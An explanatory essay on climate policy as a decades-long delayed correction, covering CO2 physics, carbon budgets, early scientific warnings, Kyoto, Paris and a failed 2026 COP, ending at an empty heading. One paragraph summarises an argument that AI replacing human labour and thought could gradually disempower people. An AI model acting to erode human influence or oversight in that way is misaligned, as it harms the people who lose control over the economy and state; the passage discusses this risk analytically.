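# Climate policy as a decades-long delayed response, and what its delays suggest about AI-driven disempowerment

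## What does it mean to call climate policy a delayed correction?

Climate policy consists of the laws, taxes, subsidies and treaties that governments use to try to limit global warming. Its main target is carbon dioxide (CO2), which people release by burning coal, oil and natural gas, making cement and clearing forests. Scientific advisers to the US president described the risk in a 1965 report. Governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992, and the first binding emission targets came into force in 2005. Yet total CO2 emissions in 2026 are on course for a record high, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

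Calling this history a delayed correction means judging it roughly as an engineer would judge a thermostat. A quantity drifts to where it does harm, somebody detects the drift, and somebody acts to bring it back. The climate correction has started, since policies exist and some of them work, but the harm has kept growing throughout. The delay is partly human and partly physical, and the physical part determines how much harm each year of human delay causes.

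### How CO2 warms the planet

Sunlight arrives mostly as visible and near-infrared light, which CO2 barely absorbs. The ground warms and emits thermal infrared radiation, which CO2 absorbs well. Oxygen and nitrogen, which make up most of the air, do not absorb it because their molecules are too simple. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *How Exactly Does Carbon Dioxide Cause Global Warming?* explains that whether a molecule can absorb infrared depends on its geometry and composition.

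CO2 soon re-emits the energy it absorbs in all directions, including back towards the ground. Much of the heat therefore escapes to space only from high up, where the air above holds too little CO2 to absorb it. *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming* (Wordsworth, Seeley and Shine, 2024) describes how, as CO2 increases, heat escapes from a higher level, where the air is thinner and colder, and colder air radiates less. The Earth then sends out less energy than it takes in from the sun, and it warms until the two balance again.

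Physicists call the size of that shortfall radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. For CO2 it follows an approximate formula:

ΔF ≈ 5.35 × ln(x / x₀)

Here x₀ is the starting concentration of CO2 and x is the new one. Because the formula is logarithmic, each doubling adds the same forcing, about 3.7 watts per square metre. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimates that one doubling would warm the surface by about 3 °C, and very likely by between 2 and 5 °C. The concentration in 2026 is 54% above its pre-industrial level, which gives a forcing of 2.3 watts per square metre, a little over three-fifths of the effect of a doubling. The full warming from any forcing is delayed because the ocean has to heat up as well.

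### Why the tub keeps filling

Governments can influence how much CO2 people emit each year, but warming depends on how much has accumulated in the atmosphere. Economists call the yearly amount a flow and the accumulated amount a stock. The London School of Economics' *What is meant by ‘stock’ and ‘flow’?* explains the difference with a bathtub. The water in the tub is the greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, the taps are human emissions, and the drain is the natural removal of CO2 by oceans and plants. Turning the taps down halfway slows the rise, but the water keeps rising if the taps still run faster than the drain.

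CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports in *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026) that land and ocean took up 49% of the carbon dioxide people emitted over the past decade. The rest stayed in the atmosphere, so cutting emissions by a tenth, or even a quarter, would slow the rise in concentration without ending it. Total emissions grew by only 0.3% a year over that decade, yet CSIRO still expects the concentration to rise by another 2.2 parts per million in 2026.

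Halving emissions would hold the concentration of CO2 in the atmosphere steady, but only for a while. Allan, Arias and colleagues point out in *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the IPCC's sixth assessment, that oceans and plants will absorb less CO2 once people emit less of it. Emissions would therefore have to keep falling just to hold the concentration steady, and even then the ocean, which responds slowly, would go on warming for centuries.

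### Why a carbon budget is possible

Warming from CO2 rises almost in proportion to the total amount people have ever emitted. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a middle estimate of 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. People emitted about 2,560 billion tonnes between 1750 and 2019, which implies roughly 1.15 °C of warming. Another year of emissions at the 2026 rate adds about 0.02 °C.

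The straight line is partly a coincidence. Because forcing is logarithmic, each extra tonne of CO2 in the air should add a little less warming than the one before. But as the total grows, a larger share of each new tonne stays in the air, which roughly offsets this. A similar coincidence applies after emissions stop. The ocean would keep warming towards balance, while natural removal would keep reducing the CO2 that drives the warming. Allen, Frame and colleagues (2025), in *Geological Net Zero and the need for disaggregated accounting for carbon sinks*, put both rates at about 0.3% a year and note that there is no fundamental reason for them to match. Because they do, CO2-driven warming more or less stops at net zero, when people deliberately remove as much CO2 as they still emit. The straight-line rule holds in models up to about 2 °C of warming and becomes less certain beyond that.

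Allen and colleagues trace these results to a series of papers from 2009. The negotiators of 1992 did not have them.

If a given total of emissions produces a given warming, then any temperature limit implies a maximum total. The remaining carbon budget is the CO2 that people can still emit, beyond what they have already emitted, with a stated probability of staying under the limit. The figure depends partly on choices about the temperature limit, the required chance of staying under it (such as one in two or two in three), and what to assume about methane and other greenhouse gases. For an even chance of staying under 1.5 °C, the latest estimate is less than four years of current emissions.

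A budget also shows why waiting means faster cuts later. Suppose the world has ten years' worth of emissions left at the present rate. If emissions start falling today in a straight line, they can take twenty years to reach zero, because the average over the decline is half the starting rate. If emissions stay at the present rate for five years, half the budget is gone, and they then have to reach zero in ten years, falling twice as fast.

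### From warning to effect

A correction of this kind has four steps. First, scientists give a warning. The second step is recognition, when the public and governments treat the warning as a problem that requires action. Third, governments make a decision and carry it out. A signed treaty has no effect until power stations, cars and furnaces change. The fourth step is the physical effect, which happens in stages. Emissions fall, later the concentration of CO2 falls, and the temperature responds after that. Sea level would still go on rising for centuries.

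Economists have long used a similar scheme. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), a paper on whether governments should try to steer the economy, quotes Milton Friedman on three lags: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. Friedman starts with the need for action, whereas the climate chain starts with a warning, which is easier to date. Friedman saw the lags as a reason to distrust active policy. A recession may be over by the time a stimulus takes effect, and the stimulus then pushes the economy the wrong way. The more important difference is that a late cut in emissions still helps, because CO2 does not come down by itself on any useful timescale. It helps less than an early cut because more CO2 has accumulated in the meantime.

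The steps overlap, because scientists were still refining the warning long after the first treaties, and countries have moved at very different speeds. By CSIRO's count, 40 economies that together produce 26% of the world's fossil CO2 emissions cut theirs significantly between 2016 and 2025 while growing richer. India's emissions are still rising. The total delay is therefore not the sum of four separate delays. A delay at any step still pushes back the end, since emissions do not fall until somebody carries out a decision, and the temperature does not respond until emissions have fallen a long way.

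### How long is the lag?

The response lag is the time between a warning that could have justified action and a measurable change in the thing warned about. Even if the warning is dated to 1965, the length of the lag depends heavily on the date one picks for the change.

| End point | Date | Years after 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree on the climate convention | 1992 | 27 |
| First binding targets take force | 2005 | 40 |
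| Global emissions begin a sustained fall | Not established by December 2026 | 61 and counting |

The 27-year figure is a fair measure of how long governments took to recognise the problem formally. It is a poor measure of correction, because the convention bound no country to a particular level of emissions. The 40-year figure ends with a legal obligation, but that obligation covered only some of the richer countries, and global emissions kept rising afterwards. Only a sustained fall in emissions comes close to the endpoint that the definition of the lag requires. Even that is a generous test, because the 1965 warning was about CO2 in the air and the warming it would cause, and both will keep increasing for some time after emissions start to fall.

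Fossil emissions have fallen several times and then grown again. They dipped around both oil crises of the 1970s and early 1980s, then dropped by 3.3% when the Soviet Union broke up, by 1.5% in the financial crisis of 2009 and by 5.7% in the pandemic year 2020. For 2026 the Global Carbon Project, an international group that draws up yearly accounts of CO2, projects a fall of 0.4%. The range around that projection includes a small rise, and much of the fall comes from oil, which became scarce when the Iran conflict closed the strait of Hormuz. A one-year drop is not a peak unless structural change drives it, as Glen Peters of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO says in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Peters's colleague Corinne Le Quéré thinks that faster growth in clean technology could turn global emissions around within a few years. If she is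 right, the lag may end up at about 65 years, though the date of the peak will be clear only in hindsight.

A more generous reading of climate policy could count slower growth in emissions as the first measurable change. Carbon Brief puts the growth of total emissions at 1.7% a year in the decade before 2016 and 0.3% a year since. By that measure, the response appeared about fifty years after the warning. This reading has some merit, because policies can hold emissions below what they would otherwise have been without making them fall, but emissions that grow more slowly still add to the stock in the atmosphere.

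Changing the start date makes an even bigger difference. If we count from the IPCC's first assessment in 1990 instead of from 1965, the convention followed two years later, which looks prompt. The wait for a sustained fall would still be 36 years so far. People who argue about whether the world was slow to act on climate are often disagreeing about which of these dates to use.

### Where the delay could come from

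Physical inertia explains why results lag behind action. It does not explain why action took so long. There are three main candidates for that:

- Slow recognition: the public and governments took too long to treat a scientific warning as a problem that required action.
- A collective-action problem: all countries would gain if all of them cut emissions, but each gains more by leaving the cost to others.
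- Incumbent resistance: firms, workers and states that profit from fossil fuels worked to prevent or weaken the correction.

More than one of these explanations can be true. A company that resists climate policy by spreading doubt about the science, for example, also slows recognition of the problem. But it is easy to leave one out. *A Synopsis*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows's summary of their book on the limits to economic growth, explains why growing systems run past their limits. It lists inattention, faulty data, false theories, deliberate efforts to mislead and momentum as sources of delay, but omits the case where attentive, well-informed and honest governments each wait for the others to pay.

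The same questions apply to gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these systems serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, even without a sudden takeover by any machine. As with climate change, the harm would build up slowly, and people would have to correct it before it became irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues expect the objection that people would notice and coordinate to stop it, but they do not think anyone can count on that.

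## When was the warning clear enough to act on?

The start date for the response lag depends on what scientists knew, how sure they were, and what they told governments to do. Scientists were sure that CO2 was rising well before they could usefully estimate how much warming it would cause. They had a useful estimate by 1979, nine years before a major international conference proposed a target for cutting emissions.

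### Was the CO2 staying in the air?

In the 1950s most scientists expected the ocean to absorb nearly all the CO2 from burning fuel. In a 1957 paper, Roger Revelle and Hans Suess of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography gave a reason to doubt this. Most of the carbon in seawater is bicarbonate and carbonate, and the chemical balance between these and dissolved CO2 limits how much more CO2 the water can absorb. If the CO2 in the air rises by 10%, the carbon in the surface water rises by only about 1%.

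When Revelle and Suess described the burning of fossil fuels as a large-scale geophysical experiment, they were closer to proposing research than raising an alarm, though later writers have often quoted the phrase as a warning. They thought the ocean had taken up most of the CO2 emitted until then, and they expected a significant rise in atmospheric CO2 only if fuel use kept growing exponentially, so they asked for better data.

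Charles David Keeling, also at Scripps, supplied it. From 1958 he and his colleagues measured CO2 almost continuously on Mauna Loa in Hawaii and at the South Pole, far from any large source of contamination. *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee, summed up the first five years. About fifteen thousand measurements showed that the concentration had risen by 1.36%. Fuel statistics showed how much CO2 people had emitted over the same years, and almost exactly half of it was still in the air.

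### What President Johnson's advisers told him

The 1965 report covered pollution in general, from sewage to pesticides. It discussed CO2 in Appendix Y4, written by a subpanel that Revelle chaired and Keeling sat on.

The subpanel was confident that the added CO2 came from fossil fuels. It found the other possible sources too small. Volcanoes, for example, emitted about a hundredth as much CO2 as fossil fuels. Tree rings gave further support. Fossil fuels are so old that their carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, has decayed away, so burning them should lower the share of carbon-14 in the air and in the trees that absorb it. That share had fallen in recent tree rings.

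The same people were much less sure about the climate. They wrote that they could not yet make "a useful prediction" of how large the effects would be or what form they would take. But using a calculation by the meteorologist Fritz Möller, they estimated that a 25% rise in CO2 could warm the surface by 0.6 to 4 °C. The low figure applies if the amount of water vapour in the air stays fixed, and the high one if it grows as the air warms, which traps more heat. They reckoned that a doubling of CO2 would have about three times the effect, so their range implies about 2 to 12 °C per doubling, compared with the 2 to 5 °C that the IPCC gives today. They also warned that Möller had probably overestimated the warming, because he left out the heat that rising air carries upwards.

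The subpanel projected CO2 itself much more precisely, and came close. Using a United Nations forecast of energy demand, it expected the concentration in 2000 to be about 25% above its 19th-century level. The pre-industrial level was 280 parts per million, according to State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site. By 2000 the concentration was about 370, a rise of 32%, so the projection was slightly low.

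The temperature range is harder to check. The world had warmed by about 0.7 °C by 2000, near the bottom of the range, but the ocean had not finished warming, other greenhouse gases had added to the heating, and sulphate pollution had hidden part of it. At today's middle estimate of 3 °C per doubling of CO2, a 25% rise would eventually warm the world by about 1 °C.

A reader in 1965 also had a decent reason to hesitate. The world had cooled by about 0.1 °C between 1940 and 1960, even though more than 40% of the total increase in CO2 from fossil fuels occurred in those years. The subpanel concluded that "climatic 'noise'" from other processes had masked the effect. That was a reasonable inference, but an official could fairly have wanted to see the warming before acting.

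The subpanel never proposed burning less fuel. It wrote that the changes in climate "could be deleterious from the point of view of human beings" and then immediately discussed ways to offset them. One idea was to spread small reflective particles over the oceans, preferably in the tropics, so that the Earth would absorb less sunlight. A 1% change in reflectivity might cost about $500 million a year, which the subpanel did not think excessive. It also wanted research into seeding high clouds, and it advised measuring CO2 for decades more and improving computer models. The main report suggested special taxes on polluters, as Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* points out, but the subpanel did not apply that idea to CO2.

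In February 1965, nine months before the report came out, Johnson himself told Congress that this generation had altered the air on a global scale, partly through "a steady increase in carbon dioxide from the burning of fossil fuels". Physics Today's *Climate Science, 50 Years Later* (2015) quotes the historian Spencer Weart, who writes that the issue had reached the top of government but had to compete with many other environmental problems that looked more urgent.

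### Why waiting for visible warming would not work

The subpanel hoped for useful model predictions within two or three years, and they took about that long. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, who built climate models for the US government, published a calculation that included the rising air Möller had left out. Doubling CO2 warmed their model's surface by about 2.3 °C.

Ten years later a National Academy of Sciences panel, again under Revelle, came close to advising cuts. The panel wrote in *Overview and Recommendations* (1977) that the growth in fossil fuel use might have to be reversed if further research confirmed the risk. It took seriously the argument that so much uncertainty called for doing nothing, but answered that the effects of one century of burning fossil fuels would take a thousand years to fade, so a government that waited to feel the damage would decide too late.

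In 1979 the White House science office asked the Academy for an independent check of the physics. Nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They did not consider themselves competent to forecast how much fuel people would burn, so they assumed that CO2 would double and asked what would follow.

In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would add about 4 watts per square metre of heating, close to today's figure of 3.7. The more realistic models of the time predicted that this would cause 2 to 3.5 °C of warming. Allowing for the models' simplifications, the group settled on 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. They also looked for effects that might cancel the warming, such as an increase in low cloud, and found none strong enough.

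The estimate of 3 °C has held up well. The German climate physicist Rahmstorf (2015) calls it well confirmed. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: Perspectives on a Scientific Assessment*, a review published three decades after the study, judged many of the study's findings still valid.

The group's findings about the ocean mattered just as much for policy. Earlier studies had assumed that only a surface layer about 70 metres deep would warm quickly, and that the air would come into balance with it in a decade or so. Charney and his colleagues thought that deeper water could absorb much more heat and delay the warming by several decades. By the time anyone noticed a change in temperature, there might be enough CO2 in the air to make substantial climate change inevitable. The best-known sentence in the report, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late", comes from the foreword by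 Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's Climate Research Board.

In 1965 it was reasonable to want to see the warming before paying to prevent it. The case for waiting was weaker after 1979, because governments then knew that thermometers might show little for decades even if the theory was correct. The absence of clear warming was therefore poor evidence of safety.

Charney and colleagues could not predict which regions would become drier or wetter, and their study gave no advice on energy. They also did not know when carbon dioxide would double. They estimated that it would happen around 2030 if fuel use grew by 4% a year, 15 to 20 years later if fuel use grew by 2%, and well into the 22nd century if fuel use stopped growing.

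### Two reports in October 1983

The Environmental Protection Agency's *Can we delay a greenhouse warming* (1983) was the first US government study of what policy could do about global warming. In it, Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes projected warming of 2 °C by the middle of the 21st century and 5 °C by 2100. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* presented the study as the government's first warning of serious consequences, which suggests that the 1965 report had made little impression.

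Seidel and Keyes used a model to estimate how long each of a set of energy policies would delay 2 °C of warming.

| Policy | Delay in reaching 2 °C |
|---|---|
| Ban on shale oil | Not significant |
| Tax that doubles the price of the most polluting fuel | Too small to measure |
| Much higher taxes in every country | About 5 years |
| Ban on shale oil and synthetic fuels | About 5 years |
| Ban on coal, phased in over about 20 years | About 15 years |
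| Ban on coal and shale oil | Up to 25 years |

These numbers are discouraging, especially since a coal ban was about as drastic a policy as anyone could imagine. The United States, the Soviet Union and China, which held more than four-fifths of the world's coal, would all have had to give it up. Many readers concluded that the answer to the title's question was "not much".

That reading was too gloomy. A scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory objected to it almost at once in a conference paper, also called *Can we delay a greenhouse warming*, pointing out that much of the warming in the EPA's scenarios came from other gases, such as methane and nitrous oxide, which a coal ban would do little to reduce. Measuring policies by how long they delayed 2 °C of warming also made cuts look weak, because it left out how much cooler the world would be afterwards. In 1987 the World Resources Institute,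 a Washington research organisation, instead estimated when the world would be irreversibly committed to a warming of roughly 1.5 to 4.5 °C. It found that policy could shift that date by about six decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Curbing Energy Use Seen Delaying Greenhouse Effect* (1987).

Seidel and Keyes argued that a shift away from fossil fuels could be more gradual, and therefore cheaper, if governments started immediately instead of several decades later. Officials in the Reagan administration called the report "unnecessarily alarmist".

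Those officials much preferred *Changing Climate* (1983), a report that the National Academy published the same week. Congress had asked for it in 1980, and the Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee wrote it under William Nierenberg, the director of Scripps. The committee accepted Charney's range for the warming and expected CO2 to double most likely in the third quarter of the 21st century. It advised caution without panic. It did not think the evidence justified moving away from fossil fuels yet, and it wanted to spend the next few years on research.

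Seidel later told Gizmodo, a technology news site, that the scientific basis of the two reports was "probably 98 per cent identical". He said they differed because the EPA went on to examine policy options, which an Academy report would not do. That explanation is a little generous to the Academy, because its committee included economists and its advice that the government keep its present fuels for the time being was also policy advice.

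The economists' reasoning could have supported a different conclusion. William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe, who wrote the chapter on future emissions, argued that governments should base policy on the whole range of outcomes, weighted by likelihood, rather than on a best guess. On that approach, a modest chance of very large damage is a reason to act early, much as it is a reason to insure a house. The approach also supports research, since better knowledge narrows the range, and the committee chose to stress research.

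Historians disagree about why. Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in a 2008 paper that Nierenberg played down the danger for political reasons. In their account, the scientists' chapters described a serious problem, but the synthesis at the front followed the economists' chapters and presented it as one people could adapt to, against a growing scientific consensus. They also point out that Nierenberg then helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that later attacked mainstream climate science.

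Nicolas Nierenberg, Walter Tschinkel and Victoria Tschinkel replied in 2010 with a history of how the committee worked. They are members of William Nierenberg's family, so they had a stake in the answer, but they also had documentary evidence. They found that the synthesis was a joint statement by the whole committee, including Revelle, and that other assessments of the time also expressed deep concern without recommending major policy changes.

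The reply is persuasive that the 1983 committee did not break with a consensus for immediate cuts, since neither Revelle's panel in 1977 nor Charney's group in 1979 had recommended them. Oreskes and her colleagues have a better case on emphasis. The 1977 panel and Suomi had both warned against delaying the decision, whereas the 1983 committee advised delaying it, and an administration that disliked regulation could now cite the Academy in support. All of this could be true even if Nierenberg acted in good faith.

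The following year, in the EPA's book *Greenhouse Effect and Sea Level Rise*, staff and contractors described a "largely irreversible experiment on world climate" that could raise the sea by several feet in the next century.

### From Villach to the first IPCC report

Until 1985 the official warnings had come mainly from American scientists advising their own government. That October, scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, at the invitation of two United Nations agencies and the International Council of Scientific Unions. They had new evidence that methane, nitrous oxide and the chlorofluorocarbons used in refrigerators and spray cans were together adding almost as much to the warming as CO2, so the combined effect of all these gases could equal that of a doubling of CO2 as early as the 2030s. The participants advised governments to start examining policies, including a possible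 global convention.

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought and heatwave in the United States, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the world's recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. He also said that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. Many of his colleagues accepted the first claim but thought the second was premature. His testimony made front pages, and within days a conference in Toronto produced the first prominent target for cutting emissions.

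More than 300 scientists, officials and campaigners from 46 countries attended that conference. They called for global CO2 emissions to be cut by about 20% from 1988 levels by 2005, as a first step, and recognised that stabilising the amount of CO2 in the atmosphere would require cuts of more than half. The target was not binding because the attendees were not negotiating for their governments. Fossil CO2 emissions in 2005 were about a third higher than in 1988.

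Later in 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC. Unlike earlier panels, it had governments as members, and they approved its main conclusions. This made it harder for a government to dismiss an assessment afterwards as the opinion of some scientists.

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, stated with certainty that human emissions were increasing the concentration of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the surface further. It projected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade (range 0.2 to 0.5 °C) if emissions were not controlled. The world has since warmed at a little over 0.2 °C per decade. The report also calculated that holding CO2 at its 1990 concentration would require an immediate cut in human emissions of more than 60%.

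The IPCC was more careful than Hansen about whether greenhouse warming was already visible. The temperature record fitted the models, but natural variation could have produced a change of the same size. The IPCC did not expect clear proof for a decade or more, but governments began negotiating the climate convention anyway.

### Which start date is fairest?

The definition of the response lag requires a warning that could have justified action. Such a warning should at least have included a rough estimate of the harm and a reason not to wait. It did not need to include proof, because governments routinely spend money on risks they cannot prove, such as floods and wars.

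The year 1965 is too early to start counting the delay, because nobody had yet advised governments to cut emissions. The US president's advisers had identified the problem by then, measured the rise in CO2 and projected it forward with fair accuracy. A government could have responded with cheap precautions, such as research into other sources of energy. But the advisers said they could not yet usefully predict the effect on climate, the world had recently cooled, and the remedy they proposed was to make the sea reflect more sunlight.

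Dating the lag from 1988 or 1990 has the opposite fault of starting too late. It leaves out the years in which governments had a sound warning and did little about it, so it cannot show whether official recognition was slow. The dates are good for judging how well governments kept their own promises, since there was an international target by 1988 and an assessment approved by governments in 1990.

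The year 1979 best meets the standard. Charney's group gave an estimate of the warming that has barely changed since, and explained why visible proof would arrive late. The main objection is that this was one American report with no policy attached, and that practical alternatives to coal and oil were expensive. That is a good argument against expecting a coal ban in 1980, but a weaker one against expecting efficiency standards, a small carbon tax or serious spending on alternatives, all of which were within a government's power.

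Counted from 1979, the lag is 47 years. For the first eleven of those years, governments had no international assessment that they had approved themselves, but they have had one for the 36 years since. Slow recognition by governments could explain most of the first eleven years. Slow recognition is a much weaker explanation for the next 36, unless voters took far longer to accept the problem than the officials negotiating about it.

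## What did Kyoto and Paris require, and what happened to emissions?

Governments have agreed on three climate treaties since the IPCC's first report. The 1992 convention contained no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding targets, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets every country choose its own. Global fossil CO2 emissions grew by 70% between 1990 and 2024. They would probably have grown more without any climate policy, but it is hard to say how much of that difference is due to the treaties.

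### A convention without binding cuts

Governments opened the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change for signature in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Its objective is to hold greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it does not specify that level. Industrialised countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. They were to move first because they had emitted the most and could best afford to cut. Developing countries had few obligations beyond reporting.

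The industrialised countries met the aim as a group, mainly because industry in the former Soviet bloc collapsed. US emissions rose by more than a tenth.

The convention also set up a yearly conference of its members, known as the COP. The members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they make their main decisions by consensus, which lets a few determined countries block almost any of them.

### Kyoto's binding targets

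The Kyoto Protocol limited each industrialised country's average emissions from 2008 to 2012, usually relative to 1990 levels. The European Union accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8% more.

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted an 8% cut could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. If it expected to emit more, it could buy spare allowances from another country with a target, or earn credits by paying for cuts in a developing country. If it still went over, it had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. The penalty was weak because a country could avoid it by refusing a target for the next period or by leaving. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving.

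The protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's CO2 in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36%. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, which had already objected to any treaty that exempted developing countries. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. After that, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in late 2004. It became binding in February 2005, more than seven years after negotiators finished it.

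A second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, went worse. Japan and Russia took no new targets, and many governments were so slow to ratify the amendment that set them that it took legal force only on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

### Copenhagen, Paris and the American exits

In December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen but failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would also cover the United States, China and India. On the last night a small group of leaders drafted a short accord. Several governments that had no part in writing it objected, and the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it. But the accord already contained the main idea of the Paris Agreement, that each country would write down what it was prepared to do.

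Under the Paris Agreement, governments aim to hold warming well below 2 °C and try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each country is legally required to submit a national pledge (a nationally determined contribution, or NDC) every five years, but not to achieve it. Each pledge is supposed to go further than the last, and governments review their collective progress every five years. A committee can look into missed obligations but cannot impose penalties.

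The negotiators hoped that public comparison and cheaper technology would make each round of pledges stronger, but the latest round disappointed them. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, report that 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for their 2035 pledges. No member of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, had strengthened its 2030 target. By October 2026 about two-thirds of all countries had submitted a new pledge, according to a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) summary reposted by the environmental blog Desdemona Despair (2026).

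The United States has left Paris twice. President Trump announced the first exit in 2017, but the agreement's rules delayed it until November 2020, and President Biden rejoined three months later. Trump started the second exit when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which no president had done before.

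UNEP calculated in 2025 that dropping the US pledge would widen the gap between promised and needed emissions in 2030 by 2 billion tonnes. US emissions have not jumped so far. They rose in 2025 when cold weather and expensive gas led power companies to burn more coal, but they are on course to fall in 2026.

### Who brought down the Antalya decision?

Turkey hosted the 31st COP in Antalya in November 2026, and Australia led the negotiations. The conference ran two days over and closed on 22 November without a cover decision, the political statement that usually sums up a COP. The last COP to end without one was in Copenhagen.

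Much of the argument was about the phrase "transition away from fossil fuels", which governments had first agreed to at the COP in Dubai in 2023. The final draft in Antalya left it out. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the draft reaffirmed the 1.5 °C goal while accepting that temperatures would pass it. The draft also called for electricity to supply 35% of the energy people use by 2035, and for carbon capture on a scale of billions of tonnes.

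According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), Russia and a coalition of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia blocked any mention of fossil fuels and refused to specify that the extra electricity should be clean. More than 130 parties, including the EU, Britain, Canada and many small island states, then refused to adopt the text.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU instead. Writing for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns on behalf of developing countries, they report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text included the phrase. Many developing countries were willing to adopt the draft, although they thought it weak on finance. Chatterjee and Kung also dispute the figure of 130. They count more than 100 developing countries in the negotiating groups they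 list as not supporting the EU's demand.

The convention has just under 200 members, so both numbers can't be right if they count positions on the same question, but the questions may differ. The 130 countries rejected a text that didn't mention the transition. Chatterjee and Kung describe opposition to a roadmap for the transition, a voluntary initiative that Brazil had launched a year earlier, and a government could want the transition mentioned without wanting the roadmap. Neither account is neutral, since the European Parliament belongs to one side of the dispute and Chatterjee and Kung rely heavily on unnamed people in the talks.

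The EU has the better case on the phrase itself, because every government had accepted it three years earlier and the exporters were now backing away from it. Its case for the roadmap is weaker, since no COP had adopted one. The consensus rule let the oil exporters keep the phrase out and the EU and its allies reject a text without it.

The failure probably had little direct effect on emissions, since a cover decision does not bind any country to cut them. The conference still adopted decisions on finance, adaptation and help for workers. But governments also failed to agree on their work programme for cutting emissions and on guidance on what national pledges should contain, and both items move to the next COP.

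### Emissions beside the treaty dates

The Global Carbon Project's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists annual fossil emissions from 1850 to 2024 in tonnes of carbon. The table gives these in tonnes of CO2 and adds the latest figures for 2025 and 2026.

| Year | Event | Fossil CO2 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | US president's advisers describe the risk | 11.3 |
| 1990 | First IPCC report | 22.7 |
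| 1997 | Governments adopt Kyoto | 24.4 |
| 2005 | Kyoto takes force | 29.6 |
| 2015 | Governments adopt Paris | 35.4 |
| 2025 | Deadline for 2035 pledges | 38.4 |
| 2026 | Antalya ends without an overall decision | 38.2 (projected) |

The last two rows, for 2025 and 2026, are slightly too low to compare with the older ones because they subtract the CO2 that concrete slowly reabsorbs as it ages, about 0.7 billion tonnes a year worldwide. Without that subtraction, the increase since 2015 is closer to 3.7 billion tonnes than 3.0.

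Emissions grew by an average of 2.8% a year from 1965 to 1990. Growth then slowed to 1.0% a year until 1997, largely because of the Soviet collapse. Between Kyoto's adoption and its entry into force, emissions grew by 2.5% a year. Coal accounted for half of that increase, and China, which had no target, burned much of the coal. Growth slowed to 1.8% a year in the decade before Paris and has been about 1.0% a year since.

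Emissions per person peaked in 2012 at about 4.9 tonnes of CO2 and had fallen by nearly 3% by 2024. Total emissions have kept rising because the population has grown.

The fall in fossil CO2 emissions projected for 2026 depends on oil. The Global Carbon Project expects emissions from oil to fall by 1.9% and those from gas by 0.3%, while coal emissions rise by 0.6%. Oil produces about 12.5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so a 1.9% fall is about 0.24 billion tonnes. The total projected fall is 0.15 billion tonnes, so fossil emissions would rise slightly if oil use stayed level.

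Fossil emissions are on course to fall by 0.9% in China, 1.3% in the United States, 1.5% in the EU and 1% in Japan, and to rise by 4.4% in India. CSIRO reports a 1.3% increase for the United States. This must be an error, because CSIRO attributes the change to a decrease in coal emissions in the same sentence, and the Global Carbon Project's own release reports a fall.

Total CO2 emissions have risen to a record 43.3 billion tonnes, from 42.8 billion in 2025. The rise comes entirely from land use, because dry El Niño conditions have led to peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia. Land-use emissions are also the least certain part of the total. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) puts them at about 4.4 billion tonnes in 2025, give or take 2.6 billion. It is therefore fairer to call total emissions roughly flat at a very high level than to read much into the record.

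In the decade to 2025, 40 economies grew while cutting their fossil emissions, up from 22 in the decade before. So far, increases elsewhere have exceeded their cuts.

### Why the new figures don't match last year's

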